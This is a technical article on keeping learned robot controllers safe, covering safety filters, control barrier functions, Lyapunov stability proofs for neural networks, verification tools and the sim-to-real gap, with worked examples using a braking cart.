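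Designers can reduce this computation by analyzing only part of the machine's motion. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues used an onboard controller to keep their drone level, so their analysis needed only its altitude and vertical speed. They stored the results in tables, which the filter could look up almost instantly during flight. The policy could do anything inside the safe set, and the filter took over at the edge. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, calls such a filter "least-restrictive". Its weakness is chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the policy and the filter at the edge of the set.

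The opponent can also be unrealistically strong, because it may push at full strength forever. Suppose people sometimes bump the cart with 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second. A game with a limit of 3 m/s² assumes that the push never ends and overpowers the brakes, so no state is safe. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead measures the least total disturbance that could cause a failure while a fixed backup policy is in control. With full braking as the backup, the cart at 1.5 metres and 2 m/s would hit the wall only if pushes added about 0.45 m/s to its speed. The bump adds 0.3 m/s, so the cart is safe. The guarantee holds only while all disturbances together stay within a fixed budget.

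### Learned approximations of the safe set

Neural networks can replace the enormous tables. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains networks in advance on solved reachability problems. The network then turns the obstacles a robot currently sees into a safety function fast enough for the controller to use. One of the methods searches over extreme commands instead of using a grid, and produces candidate barrier functions for machines with up to 13 state variables.

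Most of these networks learn only part of the answer:

V(x) ≈ l(x) − correction(x), with correction(x) ≥ 0

The software computes the distance l directly, and the network supplies a correction for the extra distance that the machine's momentum requires. Because the correction can't be negative, no network error can make the inside of a known obstacle count as safe. However, the safe set can still be too large if the network underestimates the correction. At 2 m/s, the cart's correction should be 1 metre. If the network gives 0.8 metres, the filter calculates a margin of 0.1 metres when the cart is 0.9 metres from the wall. The cart can no longer stop in time, and it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s even under full braking.

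*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) learns the filter without equations of motion. Its safety critic estimates how bad the worst moment will be after a given command if the best possible commands follow. The estimate is the larger of the present harm and the least harm achievable from the next state. Another network learns to correct the policy's command as little as possible while keeping that estimate below zero. Using this network was 18 times faster than trying 1,025 random commands at every step.

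One of their tests closely resembles the braking cart, because the learner has to stop before a boundary with limited acceleration. From starting states where safety was possible, the learned filter kept every run safe, and the policy earned almost as much reward as the best possible controller. Because the correct answer to this test is known, the critic's errors are much easier to find than on a humanoid, where there is no known answer to compare with.

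A learned filter doesn't come with a proof that it is safe. Zhang et al. and So et al. both say that their theoretical guarantees don't automatically carry over to the trained networks. A team that adds such a filter is therefore running an unverified policy with an unverified filter. This may still be a large improvement over the policy alone, especially if the two make different mistakes, but the evidence has to come from tests.

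### Keeping a way out

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a map of all the safe states. It checks whether a safe way out would still exist after the policy's command. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out this procedure:

1. The filter looks for a plan that starts with the policy's command, or one close to it, and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe.
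2. If it finds a plan, it sends the first command and keeps the rest as a backup.
3. If it finds none, it continues towards the safe states along the remaining part of the last plan.
4. Once that plan has run out, a simple controller keeps the machine in the safe states.

The cart's known safe state is standing still. Suppose the filter runs every tenth of a second and the cart is again 1.5 metres from the wall at 2 m/s. If the cart accelerates at +1 m/s² for one step, it will be 1.30 metres away and need 1.10 metres to stop, so the filter accepts the command. After a second such step, it would be 1.08 metres away and need 1.21 metres to stop, so the filter rejects that command and sends the nearest acceptable one, gentle braking of about 0.16 m/s², after which the cart has to brake fully.

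The plan must be long enough to reach the safe states. From 2.1 m/s, full braking takes just over a second, so a filter that planned only half a second ahead would find no plan and would intervene much too early. Derajić uses the learned safety functions as the end condition of the plans, so a short plan can end while the robot is still moving. In tests on ground and aerial robots, this approach avoided collisions better than purely geometric checks, particularly when the planning horizon was short.

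Staying close to a single intended path can leave a machine safe but stuck. Jun and Joa simulated a car with four trained policies, one for each of four parking spaces. In 50 of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policies initially preferred. A filter that followed the most likely path never reached a space in those 50, because it kept the car stopped at the wall. Their own filter scores a path by its probability under all four policies combined:

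cost = −log Σ αₘ Nₘ(path)

Here αₘ is the weight of policy m, and Nₘ is a normal distribution centred on the path that policy m proposes. A path close to any of the proposals incurs only a small penalty, so the filter can switch to another parking space without an explicit rule. With a horizon of two seconds, the car reached a space in 99 of the 100 scenarios and never collided. In the other scenario, it stalled beside an obstacle.

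Collisions were easy to avoid in the simulation because the car reached any commanded speed within a tenth of a second. Stopping from 3 m/s in that time takes a deceleration of 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter would prevent collisions in a real car, though it is good evidence that the filter gets stuck less often.

### Tests on flying and walking robots

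Fisac and colleagues tested their filter by starting a real drone in mid-air with an untrained policy. The filter allowed for unknown accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The policy's weights were all zero, so it sent no thrust and the drone fell. When the drone reached the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the drone ended up hovering just above the floor. The drone never crashed during the test, and the policy kept learning whenever it had control. After about 40 seconds the drone could climb towards its target, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres.

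In a second experiment, the filter learned how large the disturbances were. After ten seconds of flight, it fitted a Gaussian process to the measurements and took about two seconds to compute a new safe set. This set was too large because the filter had too little data. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the predicted range, and a separate check of the model kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the filter computed a smaller set and the drone resumed its task.

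In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan after 45 seconds. They had allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², but the airflow affected a lighter drone in a way the model did not include. Without the model check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it did not crash, because the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the affected area for the rest of the flight. Both flights used the same safe set and safe commands, so this experiment is the paper's strongest evidence for monitoring the model as well as the state.

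Researchers have recently moved on to legged robots. So and colleagues tested a filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 that walked through four waypoints while a small drone made random turns towards it. The filter had been trained with drones that flew straight at constant speed, so the turns were disturbances absent from its training. In 30-second runs, it had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to the final waypoint. A reachability filter trained against bounded disturbances came second.

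Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to stay out of a zone that represented a person. Over 4,096 walking runs, the unfiltered policy stayed out in 80.37% and the filtered policy in 99.95%, or all but about two. The filtered policy kept 97% of the reward. A barrier function based on a simplified model of the robot was just as safe at its most cautious settings but earned less reward.

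The researchers then pushed the robot at the start of each run. Without a filter, 21.53% of runs were safe, compared with 85.45% with the learned filter and 84.52% with the best simplified barrier function. The difference between the two filters is small enough to be due to chance. The learned filter also earned less reward, because it would let the robot lose its balance to avoid the person. The researchers didn't count a fall outside the zone as unsafe, so these figures don't measure damage to the robot or injuries from the fall itself.

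On the physical robot, a laser scanner supplied ten scans a second and the filter corrected commands 50 times a second. Boxes stood in for the person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes, and after a strong push, it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. These demonstrations show that the filter can run on a humanoid, but without a count of successes and failures, they don't show how often it would fail there.

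### When no safe command is left

Suppose someone shoves the braking cart so that it is moving at 2.5 m/s, 1.5 metres from the wall. It now needs 1.56 metres to stop, so h is negative. The filter's condition requires stronger braking than the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. If the programmer hasn't planned for this, the software might return an error or repeat an old command when the cart most needs to brake.

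A common remedy is a slack variable s, which allows a violation at a price:

minimize (u − u_policy)² + ρs² subject to ḣ + γh + s ≥ 0

The penalty ρ must be high. With γ = 4 and a policy that commands +1 m/s², the filter brakes at only 0.95 m/s² when ρ is 1. When ρ is 10, it brakes fully, which reduces the impact speed to 0.5 m/s. Learned filters are also sensitive to the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum penalty in their stopping task to a quarter of its original value, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 0.01%.

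Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor model errors can leave a predictive filter without a valid plan. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints. It always has a solution, which steers the machine back towards states where the original filter works.

Sometimes there is no safe command because the designer computed the safe set with commands that the machine is not allowed to use. For example, if the cart can brake at no more than 1.2 m/s² without losing its load, it cannot meet the wall condition for γ = 1, which requires −1.5 m/s². Adding slack would hide the mistake, so the designer should instead recompute the stopping margin with a = 1.2 m/s², which shows that 1.5 metres is already too close at 2 m/s.

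### Control steps, models and sensors

The proof behind a control barrier function assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next step. In the earlier example, the cart is at 1.5 metres and moving at 2 m/s. With γ = 12 and 0.1-second steps, the filter first approves +1 m/s², which leaves a margin of 19 centimetres. At the next step it allows +0.2 m/s², which reduces the margin to −4 centimetres. The cart will now hit the wall at 0.4 m/s, although the filter checked both commands.

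A faster control loop or a lower γ reduces this error. For the cart, γ should stay well below 10 per second, the inverse of the time step. Mestres and colleagues also point to modified conditions with enough margin to cover the time between steps.

The computer may also fail to solve the quadratic program in time. Mestres and colleagues derive formulas for problems with many constraints. They use the fact that the same few constraints usually determine the solution for many steps in a row. Their algorithm checks whether the previous set still applies and searches for a new one only if it doesn't. In a simulated aircraft, it had to search at 8 of 3,000 steps.

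A filter that runs correctly can still fail if its model is inaccurate, for example because the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. Simplified models carry a similar risk. In the stopping task, Zhang and colleagues tried a barrier function that assumed the controller could change speed instantly. It limited the speed to α times the remaining distance, and keeping to that limit requires a deceleration of α² times the distance. With α = 0.5, the machine could always brake hard enough, and 99.95% of runs were safe. With α = 3, it could not, and no runs were safe. The remedies are to include the machine's real limits in the model, allow for larger disturbances, and check the model's predictions during operation as Fisac and colleagues did.

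Measurement errors change the margin directly. If the cart's sensors can be wrong by 5 centimetres and 0.1 m/s, the filter should assume that the cart is that much closer and faster:

h = (d − 0.05) − (v + 0.1)²/(2a)

At a measured 1.5 metres and 2 m/s, the margin falls from 50 to 35 centimetres, so with γ = 4 the filter brakes at about 0.7 m/s² instead of letting the cart hold its speed. This works for errors of a known size, but not for a person the sensors miss altogether. Old measurements also cause errors. With ten scans a second, someone walking at 1.5 m/s can move 15 centimetres between scans. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how such delays affect their filter.

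### When the filter stops the robot from finishing

A filter can satisfy every constraint and still stop a good controller from reaching its goal. For example, a robot that always drives straight towards its goal may have a round pillar in the way. At the point where the goal is directly behind the pillar, the robot's whole command is to move forward, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. A small sideways nudge frees the robot if that point is unstable, but if it is stable, the robot returns to it after every nudge.

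Chen, Mestres and colleagues warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) that a filter can also make the system loop endlessly or its state grow without limit, even if the original controller would always have reached its target. An obstacle in the middle of the space can make at least one stopping point away from the target unavoidable, so the best possible result is a single unstable one.

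One remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together. An algorithm simulates the two together from many starting states and adjusts the controller's gains, the filter's γ, and the weights that determine which corrections count as small. It penalizes runs that end far from the target and ensures throughout the tuning that the controller would be stable without the filter. In simulated obstacle courses, the tuning removed some of the stable stopping points. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't yet apply to a neural network on a walking robot. A team with such a robot can at least run the filtered system from many starting states and look for places where it stalls.

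### Policies that lean on the filter

A policy that trains with a filter can come to rely on it, just as it can with a safety layer. The braking cart's policy could command +1 m/s² all the way to the wall and still get a perfect safety score, because the filter would do the braking. If someone switched off the filter when the cart was 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the cart would hit the wall at over 2.6 m/s.

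The filter can also slow learning. While Fisac and colleagues' filter was catching the falling drone, the measurements showed the effects of the filter's commands, so the policy could learn little from them about the effects of its own.

Adding the filter only after training has a different drawback, because the policy hasn't learned to account for how the filter changes its commands. On a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues' policy earned an average reward of 19.2 when trained with the filter and 9.0 when trained without it. Their policy learns to work well with the filter, so the filter has to stay on after training.

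*CBF-RL* (2025) aims to make the policy safe on its own. During training, it filters the policy's commands and rewards safe behaviour. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without the filter. Removing the filter saves computation, but safety then depends on the network again, so the guarantee that justified using a filter no longer applies.

When a robot works near people, it is safer to train the policy with both the filter and the reward and then keep the filter on. The team should log how often the filter steps in and how large its corrections are, because a sudden increase can reveal a fault in the policy, the sensors or the model before a collision. The team should also run the policy in simulation with the filter off to find out how much the robot's safety depends on it.

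## Proving that a trained network is stable

A safety filter can keep a machine within its limits, but the machine may never reach its target. A Lyapunov function can prove that the trained network itself will bring the machine to its target from every starting state in a region, including untested ones. However, the proof applies to the designer's equations for the machine, which may not match the real one, and researchers have so far produced such proofs only for small machines.

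### What a Lyapunov function proves

Write x for the state, measured from the target, and x⁺ for the state one control step later, when the policy chooses the command. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on a set of states S if:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other state in S

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every other state in S

The machine must also be unable to leave S. Designers usually ensure this by defining S as all the states where V is below some level ρ. S is then part of the region of attraction, although the whole region may be larger.

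To prove how fast the machine settles, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a stricter condition:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

A stable cart-pole could still run off its track on the way to the target. To rule this out, the designer has to choose ρ small enough that no state in S breaks a constraint.

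### A controller with two neurons

Take a machine with one state variable, which moves 20% further from zero at every step unless the controller acts:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. This network has two of them:

u = ReLU(0.5 − 0.9x) − ReLU(−0.5 − 0.9x) − 0.5

The result is u = −0.9x, clipped to ±0.5, the most the motor can deliver. The clipping starts at |x| = 0.56.

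One candidate is V = x². For positive x up to 0.56, x⁺ is 0.3x, so V falls by 91% in one step. For larger x, x⁺ is 1.2x − 0.5, which is smaller than x as long as 0.2x is less than 0.5. Negative states behave the same way, so V falls for every non-zero state with |x| < 2.5. At 2.5 the machine stays where it is. Beyond that, the motor is too weak and V grows. For example, the state goes from 2.6 to 2.62 and then 2.64.

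Now suppose the real machine moves 30% further from zero at each step instead of 20%. V then falls only if 0.3|x| is less than 0.5, so the region shrinks to |x| < 1.67. The original proof covered a start at 2, but from there this machine moves to 2.1, 2.23 and 2.40, and never comes back. The network hasn't changed and the algebra was correct, but the proof relied on a model that didn't match the machine.

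Other effects that the model omits also shrink the region. If an outside push can add up to 0.1 at every step, V is certain to fall only from states below 2, and the machine is guaranteed only to settle within 0.14 of zero. If the first command arrives one step late, a machine that starts at 2.4 reaches 2.88 before the command arrives and cannot recover. A designer who expects growth of 20% to 30% can require V to fall for every growth rate in that range, which proves stability for all of them, but only from states below 1.67.

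### How a verifier covers every state

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with two of them has up to four cases, which a person can work through by hand. A network with 300 has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so verification programs need ways to rule out many cases at once.

The simplest method is to propagate intervals through the network. The program starts with a range of states and calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. For x between 1 and 2, both neurons in the example are off, so u is −0.5 and x⁺ lies between 0.7 and 1.9. V(x⁺) could be as high as 3.61 and V(x) as low as 1, so the check is inconclusive, even though V(x⁺) is lower than V(x) for every x in the range. This happens because the program compares the highest V(x⁺), which comes from x = 2, with the lowest V(x), which comes from x = 1.

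Branch and bound deals with this by cutting the range into pieces and checking each one. Between 1 and 1.2, x⁺ is at most 0.94, so that piece passes. The pieces have to get smaller towards 2.5, where V barely falls. Even with the best possible cuts, covering the states from 1 to 2.4 takes 15 pieces, and covering those from 1 to 2.49 takes 28.

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each output depends on x. In this range x⁺ − x = 0.2x − 0.5, which is negative all the way from 1 to 2.49, so one piece is enough. If a neuron might be on or off, the program encloses its output between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the lines are:

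αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the tightest final bound. If that bound is still too loose, the verifier splits the range of states, or splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases, and checks many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools in the 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

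Satisfiability solvers search for a state that breaks the condition. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver designed for ReLU networks. Splitting every neuron into two cases makes the search grow exponentially, so the solver puts off splitting neurons, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Another solver, dReal, can handle smooth functions such as sines. When it reports that no violation exists, the result is reliable, but a violation it reports may be a false alarm caused by its numerical tolerance.

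### Checking the rules of a collision-avoidance system

The same programs can check rules about a network's inputs and outputs without a Lyapunov function. The standard example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

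Researchers wrote ten rules for these networks. Under one of them, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four rules apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The first attempts took from seconds to days per check, and some never finished. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per check, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

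Each counterexample gives engineers an exact situation to examine but doesn't show how often that situation would arise in flight. Each of the 139 proofs covers only a single advisory, so two aircraft could still collide after a series of advisories that each obeyed the rules.

For a simpler machine, proving that the network follows one rule can be enough. Suppose the braking cart's policy can brake but not accelerate, and chooses a new command every tenth of a second. At up to 2 m/s, the stopping margin shrinks by at most 20 centimetres per step. If a verifier proves that the network always brakes fully when the margin is below 20 centimetres, a cart that starts with a non-negative margin cannot hit the wall, provided the brakes and sensors work as the model assumes.

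### Training on the counterexamples

An ordinary trained policy doesn't come with a Lyapunov function, so researchers usually train the two together. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, alternate between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the policy and V to reduce the average of this penalty over a sample of states:

max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇) + V(0)²

V̇, the rate of change of V, replaces V(x⁺) − V(x) when time is continuous. The penalty is zero if every sampled state meets the conditions. The falsifier, dReal, then searches all the states for a violation, except for a tiny ball around the target where numerical errors cause problems. Any violation it finds joins the training sample, and the loop ends when it finds none. The policy starts as an LQR and was almost always linear in practice, so the neural network was mainly used for V.

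Running a solver in every round is slow. Yang and colleagues instead search for violations by following the gradient towards states where the condition fails worst. This is much faster but can miss violations, so they run the verifier α,β-CROWN after training to prove that the condition holds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the verifier's bounds during training to penalize violations over whole boxes of states instead of at single points.

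Yang and colleagues also relaxed the condition on the network. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box of states, then certified the largest level set that fitted inside the box. Under the new condition, only the states in the box with V < ρ have to move to a lower V without leaving the box, so the network no longer has to succeed from states that the proof doesn't cover.

The certified region can also extend to the edges of the box. In one example, V is the squared distance from the target and the controller works from every state in a square. The older method could certify only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of its area. With the same V in six dimensions, the largest ball fills 8% of the cube. For a drone with six state variables, a gradient search always found violations of the old condition, but the new condition passed verification.

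### Which systems have a proof

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train in two stages. They first estimate the whole region of attraction, sampling states on both sides of its edge and enlarging the training area as successful runs go beyond it. Then they remove counterexamples. Their region for the cart-pole has 330 times the volume of the previous best. For the flat drone, a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, the volume is about 150,000 times larger, equivalent to a region about seven times wider in each of six dimensions.

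| System | State variables | Result | Time for the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Chang and colleagues) | 2 | Stable | 0.6 seconds |
| Two-link balancing robot (Chang and colleagues) | 4 | Stable, with slightly relaxed conditions | 7.6 minutes |
| Flat drone (Yang and colleagues) | 6 | Stable | 1.1 hours |
| Flat drone with lidar (Yang and colleagues) | 4, plus 4 estimation errors | Stable | 8.9 hours |
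| Cart-pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Stable | 21 hours |
| Flat drone (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Stays within a set of states | 58 hours |
| Full drone (Li and colleagues) | 12 | No proof | – |

These times depend on more than the number of state variables. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where the verifier has to bound the product of V's slope and the dynamics, and linear bounds handle products poorly. Their regions are also much larger. Even so, α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds on their two-variable systems, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no answer.

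The networks are tiny by modern standards. The controllers for both of Yang and colleagues' drones have two layers of eight neurons. The drone with lidar measures distances along six rays, and a second network of the same size estimates its state. The proof for this drone holds only within 10 centimetres of the target height and at tilts of up to 36 degrees, a much smaller range than a drone needs outdoors.

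Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs of the full drone from inside the supposed region, and every one reached the target. A longer gradient search still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. The successful runs don't prove that the controller is stable. It may still be stable, since the condition might have failed only because V was a poor choice.

Progress in 2026 has mostly been in speed and in making networks easier to check. The competition included 80 checks of a Lyapunov function for a drone modelled in two dimensions, with an average time limit of under half a minute. Two tools settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The third-best tool settled only nine. To make the checks easier, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

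*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose Lyapunov function V is positive by design, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. Its method can also enlarge the certified region without retraining, but the paper leaves larger systems to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses limits on the network's curvature to get tighter bounds than simple intervals, which often give useless results on large regions.

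### How a verified result can be wrong

A proof can be correct and still cover the wrong set of states. Yang and colleagues found a programming error in earlier work on an aircraft with six state variables. The program was meant to check a whole box of states except for a small cube around the target, where every variable is below 0.1. Instead it skipped every state in which *any* variable was below 0.1. In a box that extends to 1 in every direction, this leaves out 47% of the volume, including all the states in which the aircraft is almost level. After the earlier team corrected the code, training no longer succeeded.

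Li and colleagues found a more basic problem with Chang and colleagues' method, which doesn't ensure that the policy gives the right command at the target, such as the thrust a drone needs to hover. If that command is wrong, the machine can't stay at the target, so the claim that it settles there is false. Yang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the network's output at the target from all its outputs and adding the correct command. A team can also catch the mistake by starting a simulation exactly at the target and checking whether the machine moves.

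Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organizers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as incorrect and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Rounding causes further disagreements because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network uses rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually be required to produce proofs that another program can check. Until then, I would run a second verifier on any important result and would not trust a region whose boundary depends on the last decimal place.

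### What blocks larger robots

The most obvious obstacle is the number of state variables. A humanoid with 29 joints has about 70, counting the angle and speed of each joint and the position and motion of the body. Halving the range of each variable once would produce 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) boxes. Verifiers split boxes only where necessary, but the full drone, with 12 variables, was already too complex to verify. For larger machines, the usual alternative is statistical evidence from many runs.

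None of the machines in the table makes and breaks contact with its surroundings, as a walking robot does. When a foot lands, the robot's speeds change almost instantly, and the proof has to show that V doesn't rise in that instant, whenever the foot lands and whichever part of it lands first. A walking robot also has no single state to settle at, so V has to measure the robot's distance from a repeating motion.

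Proving that a camera-based controller is stable requires a model of what the camera would see from every state. Yang and colleagues wrote a formula for six lidar rays but left images to future work. One benchmark in the 2026 competition replaces the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 checks, but the checks tested only whether the controller stayed close to a simpler approximation, not whether the aircraft was stable. The results also cover only images the generator can produce, so a kind of glare missing from its training data could still cause the real controller to make errors.

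The last obstacle is that the dynamics may be unknown. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) learns a controller from measurements, and dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with only three state variables. If the form of the equations is known but some values change, such as a robot's load, the designer can make the controller and V depend on these values, as *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) does. The verifier then has to cover every combination of the state and these values, so each value adds a dimension.

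### Proofs written by AI

AI has started to write both the verifiers and the proofs. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It scored 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344 and had no incorrect results in the main part of the contest.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose Lyapunov and barrier functions, and a policy where one is needed. Satisfiability solvers check the conditions they can handle. For the rest, the model writes a proof in the language Lean, and a small program checks every step. If a proof fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The statement to be proved stays fixed, so the model can't succeed by weakening it.

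In one example, the dynamics included a cosine and the states had no upper limit. The solvers settled three of the four conditions, but the only solver that could attempt the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. The language model proved that condition in Lean on the third attempt. The method verified 81 of 105 problems, including 22 for which solvers alone could not complete the proof.

These proofs are about mathematical models, and the policies are short formulas instead of trained networks. The proofs don't cover the rounding, late measurements and programming errors that control software also has to deal with. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) supplies some of the groundwork with a Lean library that includes Lyapunov's stability theory. But according to *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), control researchers have not yet widely adopted proof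 assistants such as Lean, although AI increasingly helps with writing the proofs. So far, AI-written proofs apparently cover the mathematics of control but not the software that runs on robots.

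## Moving the controller from simulation to hardware

Proofs about a network and scores from a simulator both apply to a mathematical model of the machine. The real machine differs from the model in many small ways, and a controller that works close to its limits has no margin for these differences.

Take the braking cart at 2 m/s, 1.0 metre from the wall. With the nominal brakes of 2 m/s², it is exactly at the edge of its safe set. If the real brakes slow it at only 1.5 m/s², it reaches the wall at

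√(v² − 2ad) = √(4 − 2 × 1.5 × 1.0) = 1 m/s

If the brakes also respond 0.1 seconds late, the cart first rolls 0.2 metres at full speed. That leaves 0.8 metres for braking, and the cart hits the wall at √(4 − 2.4), or about 1.26 m/s. It needed 0.2 + 4/3, or about 1.53 metres, to stop.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this gap from the inaccuracy of the simulator itself. For example, a policy trained on a simulated cart that brakes at 1.5 m/s² would stop safely on a real cart that brakes at 2 m/s², even though the simulator was wrong. Developers therefore do not need a perfect simulator, which would be impossible to build.

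### How each difference shows on the machine

Most of the symptoms in this table come from the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues:

| Difference from the simulator | What the team sees |
|---|---|
| Mass or friction | The machine overshoots its target or stops short |
| Motor behaviour | Jerky or late movements, especially at high speed |
| Delay | Oscillation or shaking limbs |
| Contact | Slipping feet, dropped objects, jammed parts |
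| Sensing | Errors in new lighting or during fast motion |
| Battery | Weak movements under heavy load or late in a run |
| Wear and heat | Results that drift over days, new vibrations |

Delay causes oscillation because the controller corrects an error that has already changed. Suppose a joint moves back towards its target at k times the error measured T seconds earlier:

ẋ(t) = −k x(t − T)

If k is the controller's gain and T is the delay, the joint starts to overshoot when kT exceeds about 0.37, and its swings grow without limit when kT exceeds about 1.57. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, those thresholds are k = 3.7 and k = 15.7 per second. In a simulator without delay, every positive k is stable and a higher k corrects errors faster, so training tends to produce a high-gain policy that shakes on the real machine.

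Battery trouble is easy to mistake for a bad policy because the robot is weakest during its hardest movements, when the motors draw the most current and the voltage drops most. Contact is difficult to simulate because real materials deform, stick and slip. *Closing the Reality Gap*, a 2026 paper on a robot hand, also attributes the difficulty to simplified object shapes and missing data on stiffness and friction.

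The team's own software can also widen the gap between simulation and hardware. Speed limits, signal filters and virtual walls often exist only on the real machine, so the policy has never run with them. The simulator's definition of success may also be wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a part that reaches the right depth in a simulated slot but would not hold in a real one.

To find the cause, a team can send the same recorded commands to the machine and the simulator and compare the motion:

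replay error = (1/N) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

Here N is the number of time steps and s is the state. The replay has to last long enough for errors to build up. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, replayed a humanoid's motions with and without a learned correction, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. Over a quarter of a second, the correction made little difference: the average position error was 19.5 millimetres without it and 19.9 with it. Over a full second, the correction reduced the error from 80.8 to 37.9 millimetres.

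### Measuring the parameters

If the equations have the right form, the team can measure their constants, which engineers call system identification. The tests have to distinguish between causes that can produce the same result. A cart that takes 1.53 metres to stop from 2 m/s could have brakes that slow it at 1.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, or brakes that slow it at 1.30 m/s² and no delay. A second test at 1 m/s would show which is right, because the cart with the delay needs 43 centimetres to stop and the other needs 38. Without that test, a team that wrongly assumed no delay would brake five centimetres too late at 1 m/s, and the cart would hit the wall at about 0.4 m/s.

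To measure whole legged robots, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, held each robot's body in the air and swung its legs at steadily rising frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds. A computer then replayed the commands in 4,096 simulated robots and searched for the parameters that best reproduced the motion. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such parameters: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. The search took 10 to 24 hours. It found a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on two of the robots.

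The walking policies were trained with varied terrain, ground friction and pushes, but the measured parameters were not randomized. The policies worked on the real robots. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than it did with earlier methods. The new policies were also trained with a reward based on energy losses, so better measurements don't account for the whole saving.

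Measuring one part on a bench is not enough. Bjelonic and colleagues found that the fitted inertia of one hip joint on the complete robot was about four times what they expected from the drive alone. Measurements also become outdated, because friction and play in the gears change as the machine wears.

### Learning how the motors behave

Some motors are too complicated to model with a few constants. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, and an earlier model of such a drive had nearly a hundred parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced that model with a small neural network that computed a joint's torque from its position error and speed at that moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier.

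Collecting the training data took under four minutes. The robot moved its feet up and down at many frequencies while someone disturbed it by hand, and its 12 identical drives together supplied over a million samples. On data held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly.

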